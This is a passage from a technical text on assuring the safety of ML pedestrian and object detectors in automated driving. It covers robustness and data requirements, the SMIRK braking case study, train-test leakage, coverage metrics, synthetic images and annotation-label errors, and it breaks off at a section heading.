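For robustness, Paterson and colleagues require the same average precision of 0.90 across a list of conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. The requirement does not specify whether the detector must reach 0.90 in every combination or only on average across them, which could hide a complete failure in thick fog. Experts choose the ranges, and labels such as "high" still need a measurable definition.

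An experiment can replace some of this expert judgement. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's either. They measure the size of a change as

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 for a perfect copy. If people cannot see the change, or if it improves the image, Δᵥ is 0. This works better than using the settings of the image-editing software, because the same increase in brightness can reveal an object in a dark image and hide one in a bright image.

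They started with 50 image transformations and used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to select those relevant to safety. The experiment covered eight, including frost, blur, brightness and sensor noise. About 2,000 people recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds and had to decide whether it showed a car. For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, with five people judging each image. They then found the value of Δᵥ at which people's performance dropped significantly. This value sets the range for two requirements:

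- Correctness-preservation: the model must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. For frost, this applies up to Δᵥ = 0.84.
- Prediction-preservation: the model must keep its original answer as reliably as it does for barely altered images. For frost, this applies up to 0.91. Testers need no labels for this check.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because of the test itself. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was correct on 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of the images with added noise. The test subtracts an allowance for sampling error, here about 1.0 percentage point. With the same allowance, a model that scored 99.53% on the originals would need more than 100% on the noisy images to pass. Larger test samples would reduce this problem.

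Of the six classifiers compared, the one with the highest accuracy on noisy images ranked fifth for keeping its answers unchanged.

The experiment used one yes-or-no question about still images, and Hu and colleagues leave object detection to future work. The limits also apply only to similar images. For frost, the correctness limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when Hu and colleagues switched to a data set with much lower resolution. A carmaker would therefore have to repeat the experiment with images from its own camera.

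Both requirements compare a model with itself, so a poor model can pass. In one of the paper's illustrations, a classifier satisfies correctness-preservation by getting one of three original images right and a third of the altered ones. A robustness requirement therefore needs to be paired with a performance requirement. It is also doubtful that the limits of human vision should cap what is required of a car. The method requires nothing of the model in fog too thick for people to see through, but the car must still not hit anyone. The safety case must then rely on another sensor or exclude such fog from the ODD.

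### SMIRK: one pedestrian on an empty road

Borg and colleagues set both kinds of requirement for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, and published the results. They deliberately chose a very narrow ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

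When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK uses a small YOLO model to look for a pedestrian in the camera image. If the model detects one, an out-of-distribution check tests whether the object resembles the training data, and a set of rules tests whether the detection is physically plausible, for example by rejecting a pedestrian who appears to be in midair. If the detection passes both tests, SMIRK brakes at full force.

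The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls "ghost braking". This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it.

The simulator offers eight pedestrian figures. The team trained the detector on three and used two for internal tests. Three were left for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not developed the model ran the verification, with these results for the six performance requirements:

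| | Requirement | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | At most 7% misses within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| 3 | False positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| 4 | At most one miss in 99% of five-image sequences within 80 m | Two or more misses in 0.13% | Two or more misses in 2.3% |
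| 5 | Position error of at most 50 cm within 80 m | Largest error 12.8 cm | Same published figure |
| 6 | At least 10 images per second | Not reported separately | About 19 per second at the slowest |

The four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres. The component must work in every situation in the ODD, and must identify pedestrians of any size or appearance, in any upright pose. None of the four requirements sets a numerical target, so the team compared results for groups such as runners, walkers, women and children.

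SMIRK does not meet all six of its requirements as written, with or without the check, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. Requirement 4 allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but they apply a limit of 3% in their published results. With the check, SMIRK has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which satisfies only the looser limit. Without the check, it easily satisfies requirement 4 but violates requirement 3.

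The "accuracy" in requirement 1 is also misleading. It divides correct detections by all images, including about 5,900 without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. If a tenth of the test images contained no pedestrian, a perfect detector would fail the requirement. The recall of the detector alone, 99.86%, describes its performance much better.

### The check and the construction worker

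The out-of-distribution check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. The team trained it on the training images, so it should reconstruct similar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and keeps rejecting it in all later frames. SMIRK switches the check off within 10 metres, where the check could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

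In verification, the check removed every false detection of a geometric shape and cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23. But it raised misses from 210 to 2,972. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) notes that filtering of this kind can never improve recall, because it removes detections without adding any.

Of the 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, 2,546 involve the construction worker, 203 the child and 13 the woman. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 9% of the images showing that figure. The overall miss rate of 3.2% meets requirement 2, but the worker's rate does not. A likely reason is that the training figures wore only casual or business clothes.

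Borg and colleagues analysed children separately because the detector had the most trouble with them, mainly beyond 80 metres. SMIRK met the limits for children within its range, but the same analysis for the construction worker would have shown a failure. That failure matters for the robustness requirement on appearance, especially because road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a country road.

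The final tests used 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian and 13 towards a geometric shape, each repeated with small random changes. In the 25 original pedestrian drives, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two crashes, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both crashes counted as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. SMIRK never braked for a shape. Four of the 25 pedestrian drives involved the construction worker, which is too few to reveal the problem reliably.

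### Two limits on missed pedestrians

Requirements 2 and 4 both limit misses, so they should fit together. If the detector misses each image independently with the permitted probability of 7%, the probability of two or more misses in five images is

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 0.042.

About 4.2% of sequences would therefore contain two or more misses, but requirement 4 allows only 1%. Meeting that limit would require a miss rate of about 3.3% per image. The two requirements do not strictly contradict each other, because requirement 4 covers pedestrians within 80 metres and the other covers those within 50. But it is odd that the stricter limit covers the longer range, since a miss close to the car leaves less time to recover.

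SMIRK's misses are far from independent. The detector alone missed 0.14% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. Independent misses at this rate would affect about 0.002% of sequences, but 0.13% were affected, roughly 70 times as many. Many of the runs of misses probably occur as a pedestrian enters or leaves the picture. The detector missed 165 images of pedestrians at the edge of the frame, the same as its total number of misses within 50 metres. The check adds longer runs because SMIRK never rechecks an object it has rejected.

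Requirement 4 also permits behaviour the team is unlikely to have intended. A detector that misses pedestrians in exactly every fifth image satisfies it, with a miss rate of 20%. So does a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every image, if all pedestrians appear in the same number of images. A limit on consecutive misses of any single pedestrian would match the hazard more closely.

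### What counts as the best model

The default formula for choosing among candidate models in SMIRK's version of YOLO gives 10% of the weight to average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 90% to the mean of average precision over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This favors models that draw tightly fitting boxes.

Suppose model A scores 0.99 on the first measure and 0.60 on the second, while model B scores 0.95 and 0.70. The default formula gives A 0.64 and B 0.73, so it selects B. Borg and colleagues used only the first measure, which would select A. They wanted a formula that was easy to interpret, and for emergency braking it seems more important to find the pedestrian than to draw a tight box. Still, the measure barely reflected the harm done by the check, which raised the number of misses fourteenfold but lowered average precision within 80 metres only from 0.9945 to 0.988. Both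 values are far above the 0.90 in the stop-sign example.

The team also had to agree on what a false positive was, because a predicted box can overlap a pedestrian too little to count as a match even though braking is correct. Most of the false positives that remained after the check were distant children with poorly fitting boxes. Borg and colleagues therefore use "ghost braking" only for errors of the whole system and "false positive" only for errors of the model. They also count false positives per image, because a false-positive rate would require a count of true negatives, and the places where a detector correctly drew no box can't be meaningfully counted.

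Simulated negative examples caused a different problem. Only about 2% of the development images contained no pedestrian, and about 0.2% contained a cylinder. The detector needed the cylinder images to learn to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. But when the verification engineers introduced new shapes, pyramids caused roughly half of the false positives. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify negative examples for simulated data remains an open question.

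### Where the thresholds come from

SMIRK's 93% accuracy limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team adapted most of the other performance requirements from earlier research on pedestrian detection. The four-second limit comes from the system SMIRK is modelled on, and the team checked it against braking distances. They chose the IoU limit of 0.5 after looking at sample images and discussing them. Reusing published numbers makes projects easier to compare, but a number that suits one car may be wrong for another.

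Borg and colleagues write that they validated the 93% limit in a feasibility study and later in system tests. But the detector in those tests performed much better than the limit requires, so its success does not show that 93% is enough. A more convincing test would degrade the detector until it barely met every requirement, then check whether the car still braked in time. Paterson and colleagues recommend this simulation approach for validating requirements.

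The confidence threshold needs its own justification. The SMIRK team set it at 0.448 to keep false positives at 0.1% of the validation images, which came from the development data. On the verification data, the detector alone produced twice as many, so the threshold did not limit false positives as well on new figures and shapes. The best threshold may also vary between scenes. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate from a single image how a detector's errors depend on the threshold. A car that adjusted its threshold this way would need evidence that the estimates were reliable.

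The vehicle team must justify the acceptable risk and the number of detections the car needs, and the model team must show that its metric captures both. In SMIRK, representatives of the partner organisations inspected the requirements together and added the robustness requirements on size and appearance, but the published case still has the mismatch between 1% and 3%. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A carmaker could not remove that record in a real safety case, because an assessor needs to know who approved each threshold and why.

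SMIRK is best regarded as an early demonstration of AMLAS. Borg and colleagues believe it was the first complete application by people who had not developed the method. Paterson and colleagues also cite a full application to a wildfire alert system, whose hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one are similar to SMIRK's. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to models that learn from rewards. The wildfire and reinforcement learning work does not test whether SMIRK's thresholds would be adequate for a camera on a real road.

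## Requirements on training and test data

A limit on missed pedestrians means little if the training and test images look nothing like the streets where the car will drive. A data requirement states what those images must contain, whereas a data description records what somebody has already collected. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, "only signs found on UK roads" is a requirement, while "about 52,000 images from German roads" is a description. If a team writes its requirements to match the images it already has, those images will pass every check and the team won't learn what is missing.

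A requirement also needs a test that the data can fail. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm, gives several. One requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, but 10,000 annotated images of an empty motorway at noon would pass. Another rejects pedestrian annotations where more than 70% of the person is hidden, which would exclude a child standing almost entirely behind a parked van. Both tests are easy to automate, but neither shows that the requirement makes the car safer, so ISO/PAS 8800 requires teams to trace each data requirement back to a safety requirement.

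### Four properties

AMLAS sorts data requirements under four properties. These examples are for a detector in a car that drives in British cities.

| Property | Question | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the images resemble what the car's own camera will record? | Streets in Leeds, filmed with the same camera behind the windscreen | Streets in Prague, filmed from the roof of a tram |
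| Completeness | Do they include all the conditions in the robustness requirement? | Pedestrians in rain, fog and low sun, from 5 to 50 metres away | No foggy images, although the ODD includes fog |
| Balance | Does each class have enough examples? | Several thousand each of cars, buses and cyclists | Fifty cars for every bus |
| Accuracy | Do recording, processing and labelling stay within set limits? | A box around the whole of a half-hidden pedestrian, as the labelling rule demands | A box around only the visible half |

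ISO/PAS 8800 has a longer list of nine properties. Balance is not on it by name, but independence between data sets is.

A data set's relevance depends on the vehicle as well as the place. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) points out that existing data sets cover only part of the urban ODD of heavy trucks and trams, whose size and sensor positions differ from those of cars.

A team cannot apply all four properties in the same way to every data set. Paterson and colleagues want development data to be balanced and complete, but say that verification data need be neither, because difficult cases should dominate them. The overall score on such a set is a poor measure of performance in ordinary driving, because it depends on the mix of conditions, as recall did in the two cities with different amounts of fog. The team has to report results for each condition separately and weight them by how often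 the car meets that condition.

### Why one drive belongs in one data set

AMLAS calls for separate development, internal test and verification data because each use of a data set makes results on it less informative. Training fits the model to the development images, so good results on those images are expected. The team uses the internal test data to choose among candidate models, and chance usually makes the chosen model's score a little too high. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true recall of 0.90, and the team tests each on 400 pedestrians. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.015, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 0.93. A fair estimate therefore requires images that were not used for training or selection.

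Leakage occurs when information about the test images gets into training, which happens easily with video. If a team randomly assigns 20% of its pooled frames to the test set, about 96% (1 − 0.2²) of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, the car moves less than half a metre between frames, so the two images show almost the same scene. A detector can then score well by memorising details of the training scenes, such as a particular pedestrian beside a particular van.

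Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured the effect of leakage using Cirrus, a Volvo Cars data set with 6,285 images from seven drives. They trained a YOLO detector on five drives and tested it on the other two, where its mean average precision was 0.486. When they copied a tenth of the test images into the training set, replacing the same number of training images, the score rose to 0.595. With all the test images copied, it reached 0.835. Copying test images is an extreme form of leakage. Training on neighbouring frames, which are similar but not identical to the test images, would probably inflate the score less.

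The same team split the 7,481 labelled images of KITTI, the data set in the stopped-car case study, into 70% for training and 30% for testing. A perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when an image changes little, was identical for 851 pairs with one image on each side of the split. Cirrus had no such pairs. Copying test images into the KITTI training set hardly raised the score from its initial 0.852. Babu and colleagues propose that if copying the first 10% or 20% of the test images adds less than 5% to the score, the split probably already leaks. But an easy task could produce the same result, because a score of 0.852 has little room to rise, so the matching images are better evidence of a leak. An assessor of the stopped-car argument should ask how KITTI was split for that argument before accepting its miss rate of 0.052.

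Training data can leak into test data even when the two come from separate drives, if those drives pass through the same streets. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists recordings from the same parts of a city as a source of leakage, along with near-identical frames. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public data sets in which the same places appear in both training and test data. Methods that build road maps from sensor data scored significantly lower when the researchers separated training and test data by location.

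Assigning whole drives, and preferably whole districts, to a single set prevents leakage between training and test data. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend stratified random sampling, which keeps classes in proportion but prevents leakage only if the team samples drives instead of frames. In his worked example, Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, a rule that alone would allow photographs of the same physical sign to appear in both the training and test sets.

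In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), ten engineers at one carmaker describe how they handle data leakage. Machine-learning engineers saw leakage as a matter of splitting data, while design and verification engineers thought more about whether the data were representative. The engineers usually detected leakage because results looked odd, and they relied mostly on experience to prevent it. A safety case needs firmer evidence, such as a log of the drive, date and place of every image.

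Strict separation of training and test data can make the test set less varied. The Cirrus test set has 1,790 images, but they come from only two drives, so it gives much less information about performance on new streets than its size suggests.

### From a pedestrian crossing to a list of data requirements

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, a study from Bosch and York, start with a rule for the whole vehicle: the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car drives on UK roads in daylight and in varying weather. They derive the data requirements in four steps:

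1. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify everyone on it or within a metre of it.
2. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five, and must place each person within 50 centimetres of the true position.
3. It must do this in every situation in the ODD and despite defined faults, such as a scratched lens.
4. Each of these demands, together with the ODD and the camera, leads to requirements on the images and labels.

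They then checked JAAD, a public collection of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe, against the resulting requirements. The table lists the main ones.

| Origin | Data requirement | What they found in JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| UK roads | Crossings of types found in the UK | No pelican crossings (a British type with signals) |
| The car's camera | Same image format and a similar mounting position | Met: suitable resolution, mounted just below the mirror instead of just above it |
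| Every situation in the ODD | A sufficient range of weather and light | Rain and snow, but no fog and no variation in the sun's position |
| Every situation in the ODD | A sufficient range of pedestrians | Children and a man with a buggy, but no disabled people, runners or umbrellas |
| Detection at 50 metres | A sufficient range of distances, up to the one the car needs | Most pedestrians very close to the car |
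| Defined faults | Images that show the effects of those faults | None |
| Position within 50 cm | Boxes that contain the whole person and are at most 10% too large | No information on how anyone checked the boxes |

The 50 metres seems to come from an arithmetic error. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows a car by about 20 km/h each second, so a car at 60 km/h stops in three seconds. It would cover 50 metres in that time at constant speed, but covers only 25 when braking steadily. The requirement still works, because the other 25 metres leave 1.5 seconds for detecting the pedestrian and deciding to stop. At the gentler 2.01 m/s² from the lidar case study, however, braking alone would take 69 metres, and the team would need images of pedestrians from at least that far away. Tracing requirements lets the team see when a change to the brakes leaves a gap in the data.

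The detector trained on JAAD performed worst where the data were sparsest. Its miss rate, averaged over several levels of false alarms, was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are mostly farther away. Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a public data set like JAAD is not enough for this safety case, though it can help a team refine its requirements.

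All five completeness requirements specify a "sufficient range" of something but set no number. A team can use this wording to reject JAAD, which has no fog at all, but not to show that a better data set passes.

### 518,400 stop signs

Defining "sufficient" numerically quickly leads to very large data sets. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues require images for every viable combination of the six features in their robustness requirement, up to 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3).

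Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of signs in each combination. A detector that misses exactly 1% would find 300 signs in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so the team needs 300 signs without a miss for each combination, or 518,400 signs in total. The signs have to be independent, so a hundred frames of one sign count roughly as one. A team that filmed 100 suitable new signs a day would need 14 years.

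Pairwise coverage is a common way to reduce the amount of data required. It requires every pair of values from different features, such as heavy rain with a badly damaged sign, to appear somewhere in the data. The six features have only 183 such pairs, and each scene covers 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen scenes are enough. With 300 signs for each scene, the total falls to about 6,000 signs. The reduction grows with the number of features. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives an example in which 20 conditions with three values each have 3,486,784,401 combinations but only 1,710 pairs.

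Pairwise coverage can leave out combinations of three or more values, such as Paterson and colleagues' example of a hard case, fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of software failures. That figure comes from general software, and a network trained on images may fail in different ways. Covering every triple of the stop-sign features would take at least 64 scenes, which still seems practical.

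*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) notes that any such count also needs a label for the conditions in each image. If nobody recorded whether the road was wet, the team cannot calculate coverage.

Cheng and colleagues add weights, so that important conditions need more images. Let *w* be the number of images that a pair needs and *n* the number available. Then

coverage = Σ min(*n*, *w*) / Σ *w*,

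summed over all pairs. If heavy rain and strong glare each have a weight of 3, their combination needs nine images. A tenth image adds nothing to the score, so the team cannot make up for a missing condition by collecting more of an easy one. But experts choose the weights, and a condition that they underestimate gets little data. The total can also mislead, since a coverage of 98% may leave out the most dangerous pair.

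A team can also use the current detector to select images, by running it on unlabelled recordings and having people label the frames where its confidence is close to the threshold or where several trained models disagree. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a related loop, the "data flywheel", in which a company collects wrong predictions from cars in use, relabels the images and retrains the model. Selecting images this way finds weaknesses that no expert listed and saves labelling effort. It works badly for objects that every model confidently misses, such as an unusual parked car, because there is no uncertain detection to mark the frame for labelling. The selected images are also unusually difficult, so the miss rate on them cannot be used as an estimate of the miss rate on the road.

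### Enough children, and enough variety of children

Counting the conditions in a data set does not show how much the images within each condition differ. A data set with 300 images of children may show 300 different children or the same child 300 times. SMIRK's verification data included about 29,000 close images of a child, all of the same simulated figure. JAAD's snow images show snow on the ground but no falling snow, so marking snow as covered would provide evidence only about snow on the ground. The detector's miss rate for small, unobstructed pedestrians was lower in those images (39%) than in the data set as a whole (47%).

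Researchers have proposed general measures of variety. The Vendi Score estimates how many truly different items a data set contains. It starts from a table of the similarity between each pair of the *n* images, with 1 for identical images and 0 for entirely different ones. After dividing the table by *n* and finding its eigenvalues λ, the score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ).

Any number of identical images scores 1, and *n* entirely different images score *n*. For two images with a similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is 1.65. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani et al., 2026) objects that such scores mostly ignore the geometry of the data. Its measure, PLDiv, treats the data as a cloud of points and summarises the cloud's shape.

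A high diversity score does not necessarily mean a better detector. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) compared several diversity measures on handwritten digits and about 108,000 chest X-rays. On the X-rays, rankings by the Vendi Score and other image measures that need no reference data had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the trained classifiers' performance. Changing how similarity was calculated also changed the ranking of the digit sets. The Fréchet Inception Distance tracked performance better, but it measures how closely a data set resembles a chosen reference set, which is closer to relevance than to diversity.

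In the same study, adding X-rays from a second scanner led the classifier to learn a shortcut, a clue that works in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. The same could happen with driving data if, for instance, most of the night images with cyclists came from one camera.

Medical images differ greatly from street scenes, so these results justify only caution. For now, a requirement based on countable items seems easier to defend, such as at least 300 different children, from at least 50 drives, in summer and winter clothing. A Vendi Score can still help the team find near-duplicates.

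### What changes when the mix changes

Object detectors can perform much worse in conditions missing from their training data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection and tested them in bad weather and at night. Compared with clear daytime scenes, mean average precision fell by at most 3% in fog, by 19% to 35% in rain and by 50% to 63% at night.

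The average hides large differences between classes.

| Class | Examples in training | Fall in average precision at night | Examples in the night test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 22–34% | 2,000 |
| Person | 16,784 | 35–49% | 829 |
| Truck | 7,424 | 73–91% | 22 |
| Bus | 2,732 | 77–88% | 57 |

Performance at night fell more for the classes with fewer training examples, which fits the idea that rare objects need extra data. But four classes are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways. Each of the three YOLO models found 5 of the 22 trucks at night, but their true recall for trucks could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. The test images also come from another data set, with different cameras and roads, so darkness may not explain the whole drop. Testing the detectors on clear daytime images from those same roads would separate the effect of darkness from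 that of the change in data set.

Mahin and colleagues did not vary the training mix, but *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares detectors trained on day or night images and finds that they perform best in the lighting they were trained on. The gain from matching can be small. For overcast scenes, mean average precision was 65.5% with matching training data and 62.1% without. Night also remained harder than day even with matching data. One detector reached 63.9% when trained and tested on day images, but 49.8% when trained and tested on night images. A carmaker whose detector fails at night therefore cannot assume that more night images will close the gap, and may need a better sensor or a narrower ODD.

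To justify a requirement such as "at least 20% night images", a team would have to keep the total number of images fixed, train with several shares of night images, and plot the day and night miss rates for each share. With a fixed total, every added night image replaces a daytime one, so the plot would also show how much daytime detection worsens.

### Synthetic rain and fog as evidence

Some combinations are too rare or dangerous to film, so teams fill these gaps with synthetic images. In Hawkins's example, the real data had too few images with heavy rain. The team added fog with simple mathematical models, and glare and rain with generative AI. They checked a random sample of the generated images for relevance and accuracy.

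A common fog model shows what such an image contains. It replaces the brightness *J* of each pixel with

*I* = *J* *t* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *t* = e^(−β*d*).

Here *d* is the distance to the object, *A* is the brightness of the fog and β is its density. Visibility is roughly 3/β, so people can see about 100 metres when β = 0.03 per metre. A sign 80 metres away then keeps 9% of its contrast, and one at 40 metres keeps 30%. A team that uses this formula can state its results in metres of visibility, which an assessor can compare with the ODD. But the formula leaves out the glow around headlights and the droplets on the windscreen.

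Training on synthetic images poses relatively little risk to the safety argument, since tests on real images will show whether they helped. Synthetic images are also useful for finding weaknesses, because the team can look for the same failures on the road. Successful detection in a generated scene is harder to interpret. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest adding simulated scenes with hazardous shadows to the test data, and say that these provide objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. That claim is too strong unless the team has first shown that the detector makes similar errors on real and simulated shadows.

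A team can check this wherever it has both real and generated images. Suppose the detector misses 60 of 500 signs in real fog but 25 of 500 in generated fog of the same density. The generated images then understate the miss rate by more than half, even if they look perfectly realistic. If the miss rates matched in moderate fog, that would support using generated images of somewhat thicker fog, but the support weakens the further the density goes beyond that of the real images.

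Synthetic data can also leak information between the training and verification sets. If the same generator produces the rain in both, the detector may learn that generator's rain and pass verification even though it would fail in real rain. Leakage also occurs if the team makes verification images by adding fog to scenes from the development data. The data log must therefore record the original image and the generator used for every synthetic image.

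Simulated driving scenes also need a check that the events in them are possible. *WM-Cov* (2026) includes this check in its coverage measure, which classifies each simulated scenario by road conditions, behaviour, type of failure and whether its outcome is admissible as test evidence. Developers choose how often each scene appears in the simulated data, so the miss rate per kilometre in the safety case must still come from real-road data, even when the simulated scenes are valid.

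## Annotation quality and the reference labels used in tests

Somebody also has to annotate what the images show. Tests use some of these annotations as the correct answers, which engineers call reference labels or ground truth. If these labels are wrong, the miss rate in the safety case is wrong too, even if the images meet every data requirement.

### Four kinds of quality

"Annotation quality" can mean four things. Annotations are complete if every object that needs a label has one, correct if each label gives the right class, precise if each box fits its object tightly, and consistent if the same case always gets the same label.

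| | Construction worker | Person behind a parked car | Vehicle changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No label, because the rules mention only "pedestrians" | No label, because only the head is visible | No label while another car partly hides it |
| Correctness | Labelled as a traffic cone | Labelled as a passenger in the car | Assigned to a lane it has already left |
| Precision | Box includes the worker's shovel | Box cuts off a visible arm | Box points several degrees away from the vehicle's heading |
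| Consistency | "Pedestrian" in one image, "other" in the next | Some boxes cover the whole body, others only the visible part | Some annotators switch lanes when a wheel crosses the line, others when the vehicle's centre does |

Labels can be inconsistent even when each follows a sensible rule. If a car hides the lower 60 pixels of a person 100 pixels tall, and the detector boxes the whole body while the reference label covers only the visible part, the IoU is 0.4, too low to count as a match. In the lane change, one rule may place the car in the new lane when its side reaches the line, and another when its centre does. For a car 1.8 metres wide moving sideways at 1 metre per second, these moments are 0.9 seconds apart, so at 30 frames per second the rules give different lanes in 27 frames. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports that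 practitioners said consistency troubled them more than pixel precision, perhaps because such conflicts are invisible in any single image.

### Agreement between annotators

To check consistency, a team can have two people label the same objects. Some of their agreement will be luck, so many teams calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of objects on which the two agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random.

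Suppose two annotators sort 100 people into "pedestrian" and "road worker". Both choose "pedestrian" for 84 people and "road worker" for 4, and they disagree about the other 12, six in each direction. They agree on 88%, but each uses "pedestrian" 90 times, so the agreement expected by chance is *p*ₑ = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and κ = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. The low kappa is appropriate because at least one annotator chose "road worker" in 16 cases, and both chose it in only four of those. If both classes had been equally common, 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

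Even specialists can confuse kappa with percentage agreement. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) equates a kappa of 0.8 between two researchers with 80% agreement. With two equally common categories, a kappa of 0.8 requires 90% agreement.

Labels with a high kappa can also contain two kinds of error that matter to a safety case. Kappa is calculated only from objects that somebody has already marked, so it excludes pedestrians whom both annotators overlooked. And it doesn't detect mistakes that both make for the same reason. If the instructions exclude road workers from the pedestrian class, annotators who follow them perfectly reach a kappa of 1, and the detector may learn to ignore road workers.

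Annotators can make the same mistake as each other when they label lidar scans. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, but all the boxes for that scan refer to a single reference moment. A car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres during the scan. If an annotator fits its box to laser points measured 30 milliseconds after the reference moment, the box is 0.9 metres ahead of where the car was at the reference moment. A second annotator looking at the same points will put the box in the same wrong place.

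Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues looked for this error in ten recordings each from Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private data set (*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They estimated how each vehicle was moving, shifted its laser points to where they would have been at the reference moment, and refitted the box. Some of the original boxes were misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel. The errors grew with speed and were no smaller for vehicles close to the sensor.

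In the Argoverse 2 recordings, which had the fastest traffic, label errors along the direction of travel had a standard deviation of about 45 centimetres. Errors across the whole data set are probably smaller. Pedestrians move too slowly for the effect to matter much, but a team could not use these labels to show that its detector places moving cars within 50 centimetres of their true positions.

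### Errors in training and errors in tests

Wrong reference labels corrupt the test that would otherwise reveal weaknesses in the model, including any caused by wrong training labels.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlooked 20 of them. The detector misses 10 of the 980 labelled pedestrians and 15 of the 20 unlabelled ones. The measured miss rate is 10 / 980, or 1.0%, but the true rate is 25 / 1,000, or 2.5%. If the highest allowed miss rate is 2%, the detector passes the test even though its true rate is above the limit. The test also counts the five unlabelled pedestrians it did detect as false positives.

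Labelling more images in the same way would make the 1.0% look more exact without bringing it closer to 2.5%. The missing labels distort the rate this much because the detector mostly misses the same people as the annotators. Small or half-hidden people are hard for both to detect. If the detector had missed only 1% of the unlabelled pedestrians as well, the reported rate would have been right.

A team can audit its reference labels to estimate how much missing labels affect the measured miss rate. Suppose a second group labels a random sample of the images from scratch and finds 200 pedestrians, four of whom had no original label. The estimated share of unlabelled pedestrians is 2%, but with such a small sample it could be as high as 5%. At 5%, there would be about 52 unlabelled pedestrians in addition to the 980 labelled ones, or 1,032 in total. If the detector missed all 52, its miss rate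 would be 62 / 1,032, or 6.0%. The team can lower this upper limit by auditing more images, or by checking how many of the newly found pedestrians the detector had detected.

### Experiments with damaged labels

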